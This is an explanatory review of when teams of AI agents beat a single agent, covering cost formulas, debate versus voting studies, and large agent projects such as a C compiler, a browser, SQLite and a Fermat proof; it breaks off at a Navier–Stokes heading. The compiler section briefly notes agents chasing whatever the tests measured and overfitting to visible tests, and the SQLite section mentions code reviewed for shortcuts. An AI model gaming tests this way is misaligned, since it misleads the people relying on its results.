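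A task that needs many tools does not always call for a team. Kim and Liu found that coordination overhead rises disproportionately on tasks that require more tools, such as coding with 16 or more. Specialists probably help most when each part of a task needs only its own tools, because otherwise agents have to keep requesting help from one another.

A single agent can also get some of these benefits. It can run several searches at once, summarise its context when it gets long, and look up tools as it needs them instead of loading them all at the start. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams of agents, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked just as well.

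### The limit on speed

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, and 20 of those minutes go on steps that have to happen in sequence, such as planning at the start and writing the answer at the end. Even if other agents finished the remaining 80 minutes of work instantly, the job would still take 20 minutes, so no team can do it more than five times faster than one agent.

More generally, if a fraction s of the work is sequential and n agents share the rest equally, the speed-up is given by a formula known as Amdahl's law:

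speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This assumes that coordination takes no time. In practice, the orchestrator has to write a brief for each agent and read its report. If this adds a fraction c of the original time for each agent, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n + cn)

The table uses s = 0.2 and, for the last column, an illustrative coordination cost of one minute per agent (c = 0.01).

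| Agents | Speed-up with free coordination | Speed-up with one minute per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

With this coordination overhead, nine agents finish fastest, and a hundred take longer than one. Uneven work reduces the speed-up further. If four subagents finish in two minutes and the fifth takes twenty, an orchestrator that waits for all five waits twenty minutes.

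Anthropic reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut its research system's time by up to 90% on complex requests. A 90% cut is possible only if at most a tenth of the original work had to be done in sequence. Anthropic also says that teams often take longer overall than single agents. Both can be true because the 90% figure is relative to doing the same searches one after another, and a single agent would usually do fewer searches.

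Teams can also be less accurate than a single agent on sequential tasks. In Kim and Liu's tests, teams with an orchestrator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent on a financial analysis benchmark, where different agents could each study revenue, costs or competitors. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark in which each step depends on earlier ones, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. Kim and Liu attribute the loss to communication between agents, which broke up the reasoning and left less of the budget for the task. They could predict the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from features such as the number of tools and how easily a task divides.

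### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature uses an orchestrator with subagents. Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, which at the time held 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each one gets an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
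3. Each subagent searches, judges what it finds and refines its next search, often using three or more tools at a time. It then reports back.
4. The lead combines the reports and decides whether to continue, in which case it can change its plan or start more subagents.
5. When the lead has enough, a separate agent goes through the report and the documents to match each claim to a source.

The early versions coordinated badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 crisis in the car industry while two others did the same research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic added more detailed briefs and rules for how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex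 research. The lead still had to wait for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the actual scores, so it could be, for example, a rise from 30% to 57% or from 45% to 86%.

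The team probably also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team costs nearly 4 times as much as a single agent at the same price per token. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

Its evidence for this comes from BrowseComp, not from the internal test. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The analysis shows that token use and success rose together, but not how much of the gain would remain if a single agent had the same token budget. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

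### A strong model directing cheaper ones

Agents doing research use most of their tokens for reading, which a cheaper model can often do well enough. In *Coordinator pattern*, a tutorial for Anthropic's developer platform, Abrams (2026) tested a team in which Claude Fable 5 planned the work and wrote the answer while Claude Sonnet 5 workers searched the web. At the time, Fable 5 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 5. The team had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States and verify all twenty facts on the parks' official pages.

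The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and 3 times faster than a single Fable 5 agent, and the workers handled 84% to 98% of the team's input tokens. But Abrams had told the single agent to check every fact with at least two separate fetches and then audit its answer. Without those instructions, the single agent read one source per fact and cost less than the team. The workers were also instructed to cross-check facts, but with no minimum number of sources, so the first comparison may still have favoured the team.

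Dividing the same work into smaller briefs raised the cost, because each worker has a fixed set-up cost. The team and the single agent both listed the ten parks from memory and made the same mistake, putting Kings Canyon tenth instead of Great Smoky Mountains. They checked all twenty facts but not the list of parks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that in Anthropic's larger test, on BrowseComp, Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a guide from a company that sells tools for Claude Code, says the team solved 86.8% of the problems at $18.53 each, while Fable 5 alone solved 90.8% at $40.56. The team therefore failed on 13.2% of the problems instead of 9.2%, and the extra failures could outweigh the savings if mistakes are expensive.

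Claude Fast reports an experiment by Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, on an easier set of problems called BrowseComp200. Delegating to Sonnet 5 workers raised the cost by 60% without improving performance. Each problem required reading about 370,000 tokens, compared with about 31 million in the full test.

A rough calculation by Claude Fast shows why the amount of reading matters. Suppose the lead's brief and the worker's report are each 2,000 tokens long. Each message is billed twice, as output from one model and as input to the other, so the exchange cost 14.4 cents at the original prices. Having the worker read instead of the lead saved $8 per million tokens, so delegation saved money only if the worker read more than 18,000 tokens.

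The real threshold must often be much higher, because delegation lost money on BrowseComp200 even though each problem needed about 20 times that much reading. The calculation leaves out the cost of setting up each worker and of any pages that more than one worker reads. It also leaves out caching, which lets an agent reread its own earlier context at about a tenth of the normal price. Each new worker starts without a cache.

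Prices have since moved closer together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at a fifth less, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 and $10 was due to rise to $3 and $15 at the end of August 2026. With Sonnet at the higher price, Fable costs 2.7 times as much per token, down from five times, and the break-even point in the simple calculation rises to about 26,000 tokens.

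Developers can also reverse the roles, so that the cheaper model does the work and calls the stronger one for advice. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, this advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5, calling Fable 5 for advice about once per task, achieved about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost.

Advice during the task may matter more than the initial plan. In another of Martin's experiments, which Claude Fast also reports, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 together achieved about 90% of the improvement Fable 5 made alone, at 34% of the token cost. The ideas Fable 5 initially ranked highly tended to work less well than those it ranked lower. Its advice during the task helped more, because Sonnet 5 kept making small improvements to one approach and rarely considered a different one.

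## Do several agents beat one agent with the same compute?

When every agent has the same information about a question, a team usually does no better than a single agent that uses the same compute for longer reasoning or more attempts. Teams can do better on jobs that split into independent parts, especially when a person who understands the job designs the split. Many published comparisons overstate the benefit of teams because the team had more compute or better tools than the single agent.

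### What a debate costs

A team of K agents that works for T rounds makes about K × T model calls. When it beats one quick answer, the gain may come from the agents' interaction or just from the extra attempts. To separate the two, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes an accounting method called PACE, which compares a team with independent samples that use the same number of tokens.

In the first round of a debate, each agent's answer costs the same as one sample. In every later round, the agent also reads the other K − 1 answers. If r is the fraction of a sample's tokens that the model writes instead of reads, the whole debate costs as much as k samples:

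k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With r = 0.5, five agents debating for two rounds use as much compute as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. A third round raises this to 35 samples. Ten agents debating for two rounds use as much compute as 65 samples.

A comparison can still be useful when the methods use different amounts of compute. If a method that uses less compute does at least as well as the team, the team's communication was not worth the extra compute. But a team's better result can be attributed to communication only if the team used no more compute than the single-agent method it beat.

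In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. A two-round debate among five agents reached an average accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a vote over five samples. Those five samples were the debaters' own first-round answers, so stopping after the first round and counting votes would have scored about three points higher than the full debate and, with r = 0.5, used a quarter of the tokens.

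### Why debate adds so little

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, each agent has some probability of giving the right answer and updates it after seeing the other agents' answers. A right answer from another agent raises this probability and a wrong one lowers it. These effects cancel on average, so a round of debate doesn't change the expected probability. Nearly all the improvement then comes from the final vote.

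Like self-correction, debate can fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and with real agents these effects may not balance so exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if each round fixes a constant share c of the wrong answers and spoils a constant share d of the right ones, accuracy moves towards c / (c + d). With c = 30% and d = 10%, this is 75%, so debate helps agents that start below 75% and harms those that start above it.

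In PACE's own experiment, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for three rounds each. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out debate being more than 3.5 percentage points better. Debate also made the agents conform. All five ended up giving the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated.

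A second test gave the agents different information, which should make debate more useful. All five agents saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six private clues that favoured the right one. Debate chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, while a vote over 30 samples, with about the same compute, did so 1.0% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. The debaters mostly failed to share what they knew. Every agent mentioned all of its private clues in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share more, but if one agent can read all the evidence, it makes sense to try that first.

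### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed the results of nine published studies, covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies tested the same teams against both a single answer and several samples, in 318 paired comparisons. The teams beat the single answer in 123 of these, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the teams were compared with several samples instead. Of the 516 configurations, 356 failed to beat a single-agent method that used no more resources than they did, 51 beat one that used at least as many, and the other 109 could not be decided either way.

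Teams scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average than a single agent given several samples. In the two studies that held both sides to the same limit, teams were only 1.2 points behind.

These averages don't show how often teams fail in general. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, one of them supplied 180 of the configurations, and the first five didn't come from a systematic search.

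### The theoretical case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same compute. Their argument has four steps.

1. Let Y be the right answer and C everything available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning.
2. The agents in a team pass on messages M, which they write on the basis of C. A message can leave out evidence about Y but can't add any that C lacks. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality and write it I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.
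3. Anything a team can do with M, a single agent can do with C, because it could write the same messages itself and then answer in the same way. The lowest possible error rate from C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible from M.
4. So a single agent that has the same budget and makes perfect use of its context does at least as well as the team.

The mathematics is sound, but real systems break its assumptions. Models do not use long contexts perfectly, and a fresh agent with a short summary may notice something that a model with a crowded context misses. Subagents can also bring in new evidence by searching the web or running tests, so their messages need not come from C. Anchan and Sen describe a related theorem by Ao and colleagues, which states that a single decision maker does at least as well as a team if the team receives no new signals from outside. Giving the single agent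 the same tools restores this assumption if the agent can handle all the results.

A deeper problem is that the third step concerns the lowest possible error rate, which real models don't reach. Five samples from the same prompt contain no new evidence about the answer either, yet voting over them raised accuracy by nearly 8 points in experiments by Choi and colleagues. Extra computation helps a model make better use of the evidence it already has, and debate is one way to apply that computation. The inequality therefore can't show whether debate or voting is better with the same compute.

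Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require combining several facts. They compared a single agent with five team designs, giving both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, meaning tokens for reasoning before the answer. These are the averages across four models and both sets:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Specialist roles | Debate | Judge picks from several answers |
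|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A hundred tokens is too few for useful reasoning, so the teams' lead in the first row means little. At 1,000 tokens the single agent is three points ahead of the best team, but at 10,000 three team designs are within a point of the single agent. The single agent usually used far fewer tokens than its limit. The limit also didn't count the tokens team members used to read each other's messages, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the teams.

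Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. With this model, debate beat the single agent on MuSiQue by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. The single agent was stopping its reasoning early, and prompting it to weigh different interpretations before answering closed more than half of the gap on average.

Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context to see when the team would overtake the single agent. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the team that worked in sequence, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the team ahead. Real agents are more likely to accumulate irrelevant text than random words, so this test gives only limited support to the idea that clutter favours teams. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment is better evidence, because a chain of agents beat a single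 agent as the single agent's history grew.

### Which tasks suit a team

Question answering leaves out much of what agents do. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the study that Kim and Liu summarised, with 260 configurations, up from 180. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five designs: a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, a debate, and a hybrid in which subagents report to an orchestrator and talk to each other. The table shows average success rates.

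| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (orchestrator) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 32% | 35% (debate) | 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (debate) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (orchestrator) |
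| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Only Finance Agent shows a large gain. Its questions divide into separate lines of research, and a single agent that followed them one at a time often covered too little. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid and crafting. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although all three could already see the inventory and only the crafting needed to be a separate job. The two benchmarks were about equally complex by the study's measure, so how well a task divides seems to matter more than its complexity.

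The budgets were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of iterations, so each member of a team got fewer than a single agent. But the single agent had almost the same average success rate as the orchestrator teams and about three times as many successes per token, so those teams apparently used about three times as many tokens. That makes the teams' losses more convincing and the gain on Finance Agent less so. The study also didn't test whether a vote among single agents would have done as well. Its "independent" teams joined their members' outputs without comparing them.

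#### The 45% threshold

The study's main practical finding is that additional agents rarely help when a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead remains. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Teams don't necessarily help below the threshold either. On Terminal-Bench, where single agents averaged 34%, the best team gained less than one percentage point.

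In the journal version, the researchers call the threshold a "practical selection rule", not a universal principle. That caution is justified because the statistical support is limited. The threshold's term in the study's equation combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. This term is significant in a standard analysis, but the researchers call the pattern only "directional" after accounting for having just six benchmarks. Chance may also contribute to the pattern, because the study used only 20 tasks each for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A single agent that gets lucky on 20 tasks will score high and make any team look worse by comparison.

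The full equation, which includes measurements of how the agents coordinated, explains about 37% of the variation in success among held-out configurations. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full equation is better at picking the best of the five designs. It did so in 87% of held-out cases, but these came from the same six benchmarks. It predicts success rates poorly on an unfamiliar benchmark.

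#### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the extra work that coordination failures caused, as recorded in the agents' logs. The figures were 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrator with subagents. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, so the failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high, and the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself, though it seemed to do more harm where single agents were already strong.

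### Teams that software designs and teams that people design

Some frameworks use a model or a search program to design the team automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them against a vote over five samples. The table compares the vote with whichever framework scored highest, using GPT-5 throughout. The last row is a financial task that the researchers created to suit a team.

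| Test | Vote over five samples | Best of six frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics questions) | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
| SWE-bench Lite | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |
| Synthetic financial task | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) |

The best framework beat the vote on only two of the five tests, and the other frameworks were often much worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, the ADAS framework scored 67.6% at nearly ten times the vote's cost. On the financial task, the best framework, MAS-Orchestra, cost nearly twice as much as the vote. On Humanity's Last Exam, the winning result in the table cost eleven times as much as the vote, but MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, only about a quarter more than the vote. This may be a real advantage, though the vote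 had only five samples.

Many of the automatically designed teams did little more than vote. Half of the 14 final designs from the framework AFlow ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers. In another framework, DyLAN, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously at once more than 90% of the time, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving DyLAN's agents expert roles, such as "theoretical physicist", did not help. With GPT-4o, agents with these roles scored 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, while agents with no special role scored 54.4%.

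The team that experts designed for the financial task did far better, raising GPT-5's score to 96.5% at a cost of $555. Each problem contains price tables for several companies and a list of trades by up to six investors. The model must find the dates on which each investor could have reached a profit target and say who could have done so first or last. In the experts' design, one agent extracts the investors' names and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations from those figures alone. Ordinary Python code processes the investors in parallel and makes the final comparison.

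This is strong evidence for the whole design, but not for having several agents. The experts knew how to solve the problem, and the agents that voted had neither their plan nor the Python code. PACE classes the result as a case of unequal tools for this reason. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not run the fairer comparison, with a single agent that follows the same plan, uses the same code and works through the investors one by one. It's also hard to tell how much the fresh contexts helped, because the paper describes the input as more than 50,000 tokens in one place but estimates an average of about 4,300 in another.

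### Can a team of small models replace a large one?

A comparison at equal compute can use models of different sizes. A small model uses less compute per token, so several calls to one may use no more than a single call to a large one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with a single 32-billion-parameter model. The team had an orchestrator and three subagents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agents had direct access to the same tools. In the results below, the orchestrator and the single agents all reasoned before acting.

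| Benchmark | Team of 8B models | Single 8B model | Single 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The small team roughly matched a model four times its size, winning on AIME, tying on GAIA and losing narrowly on the other three benchmarks. The scores suggest that AIME had 60 problems, so the team's ten-point lead there is probably six problems. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page claims that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models, but the full paper says only that they can. With reasoning turned off, the team took 7.9 seconds per question, while the 32B agent took 32.9.

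Some of the team's advantage may come from memory management. Its orchestrator worked from a short structured record of the results so far, while the single agents reread their whole history at every turn. With reasoning turned on, the single 8B agent used about 19,500 tokens per question and the team used no more than 11,700. A single agent with the same structured record might have been just as quick and accurate.

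Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator matters most. On GAIA, an 8B orchestrator with reasoning scored 23.0% with 1.7B subagents and 23.6% with 32B subagents. Other studies found that the subagents matter more. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues got better results from strong subagents under a weak orchestrator than from weak subagents under a strong one. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in changing environments, replacing Llama 4 Maverick subagents with Claude subagents raised success whether Llama or Claude was the orchestrator. A small model may be good enough for subagents that only fetch a page or run code, but in harder searches subagents have to make more of the decisions.

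### Why the results disagree

Anchan and Sen argue that the proofs favouring a single agent and those favouring a team hold different things fixed. The single-agent proofs assume that the agent uses its context perfectly. Tang and colleagues prove that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer, but their team makes several calls at every step while the single agent makes one. Both sets of proofs can therefore be correct.

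Most of the experimental results suggest that when agents share a model, a prompt and the evidence, their discussion mainly adds computation, which voting or longer reasoning usually uses more efficiently. A team helps more when its members can gather different evidence, as on Finance Agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies two other promising conditions: an outside verifier that accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, and models that make different mistakes. The nine studies did not establish a benefit from either. In a small PACE test, mixing Llama and Qwen models made their errors less alike but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points.

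The meaning of "the same compute" also depends on the user. Someone who wants an answer sooner may accept a higher token bill for agents working in parallel, while a user paying for millions of requests may prefer a team of small models even if it performs no better than a large one.

These experiments also used small token budgets. Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000 thinking tokens in their main comparison, and Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5 with cheaper workers, each BrowseComp problem required reading about 31 million tokens. No current model can hold that much in one context window, so a single agent would also have to summarise or discard most of what it read. At that scale the assumption of perfect context use fails for both a single agent and a team, and none of these studies measured which loses more.

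## What have large agent teams achieved?

In 2026, teams of 16 to about 10,000 agents wrote a working C compiler, rebuilt a database from its manual, produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. None of these projects included a proper comparison with a single agent given the same compute, so it is unclear how much of their success depended on having a team.

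### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The agents had to write it from scratch in Rust, without internet access, and it had to be able to compile the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The team had no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the task's text file. A loop then started a new session, which had an empty context and relied on notes from earlier sessions. Most agents took the next obvious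 problem, but Carlini gave some of them permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests set, even if it was the wrong one. The tests printed only a few lines so they wouldn't fill the agents' contexts. They also had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases, since agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. Each agent ran a different sample, so the team still covered all the cases.

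While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents didn't help. Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide the work. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

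The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. However, it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

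Other programmers then tested the compiler on randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026) reports that it produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Both rates are well above its 1% failure rate on standard tests, probably because the agents had spent two weeks fixing failures on tests they could see. Regehr considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student project but far below production standard.

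### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a much larger team to write a web browser. Its first design was similar to Carlini's, with equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents did only as much work as two or three and avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then switched to a tree of planners and workers, with a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue.

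With this design, the agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Lin said in an interview (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, and that people could stop them during a run but not steer them.

Cursor announced the project in January 2026 without saying how well the browser worked. Two days later, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the last 100 saved versions of the code compiled cleanly. Lin told Willison that the design tolerated small, temporary errors because requiring every change to be perfect would have held up the other agents. By then the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with JavaScript turned off. The agents had also used outside libraries for some parts that they should perhaps have written themselves.

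*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the same critic then built a basic browser in three days with a single Codex agent. It had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries. The comparison is not fair, because a skilled engineer guided the agent and the two browsers had different features, but it does show that a million lines of code is weak evidence of how much a team has achieved.

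### Cursor's two attempts at SQLite

In July 2026 Cursor made another attempt at having agents rebuild the database SQLite in Rust, a task its old team design had struggled with. The agents had the 835-page manual but no internet access, source code, tests or working copy of SQLite. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the old design with a new one, using the same models and four-hour limit for both. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know about this test, and people later reviewed the code for shortcuts.

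The new design kept the planners and workers but added measures against coordination failures such as duplicated work. Planners had to make sure no two branches of the project decided the same question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent settled conflicting edits, and several kinds of reviewer checked the work.

Cursor tried both designs with four combinations of models. The table compares them, using the Grok 4.5 runs for the measures of coordination.

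| Measure | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly at four hours, all combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Conflicting edits, Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

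The new design scored higher with every combination. Cursor stopped the old design's Grok 4.5 run early because it was getting out of control, so the lowest score in the table may come from a shortened run. That run had saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new design's run, but in many of those changes agents were probably undoing or repeating one another's work.

All four of the new runs eventually answered every query correctly. So did the old design with Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's cheaper model, as worker. With that pairing, the new design's main advantage was needing less than a sixth as much code.

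The workers accounted for nearly all of the difference in cost between the most and least expensive runs. The most expensive, at $10,565, used GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, and its workers cost $9,373. The cheapest, at $1,339, used Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, and its workers cost only $411. Planning cost about $1,190 in the first run and $930 in the second. Using Fable 5, a stronger planner, did not reduce the total further. It cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 but used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. But its workers used several times as many tokens, so the whole run cost substantially more.

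### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. The agents' task was to formalise the proof, which means writing it out in full in Lean, the proof-checking language. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, partly because most of the mathematics behind the proof did not yet exist in Lean.

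Anthropic published the first complete formalisation in September 2026, after an 11-day run in August. Dozens of agents worked on it, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof needs, so agents can see which ones to attempt next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files and lets agents search for results they can reuse.

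Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. The agents were less good at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

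People occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, but these people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two independent programs checked the proof, but it is not yet in a form acceptable for Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem at Imperial College London, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

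In November, Anthropic reported a second proof, by 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, with four co-authors, lists what the team received at the start:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description
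- the definitions used in those statements
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof
- 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

The second team did not have Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. One agent led the team, with instructions to divide the work among 999 helpers. The agents used Lean, Mathlib, Git and an ordinary shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The scaffold sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because in earlier trials on one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power.

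The second run was about nine times faster, but it used a newer model and started with milestones that had already divided the proof into 60 parts, which is some of the hardest work in a project like this. The extra agents explain only part of the speedup, because the team also needed only a third of the tokens. It had at least ten times as many agents but wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour. Many of the agents may have been waiting for Lean or for one another's results.

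Anthropic gives no cost for either run, but token prices allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists output at $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those prices, the first run's 6 billion output tokens would cost about $300,000 and the second run's 2 billion about $80,000. Input tokens would add to these costs, and Carlini's team used 14 times as many input tokens as output tokens.

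### The Navier–Stokes problem

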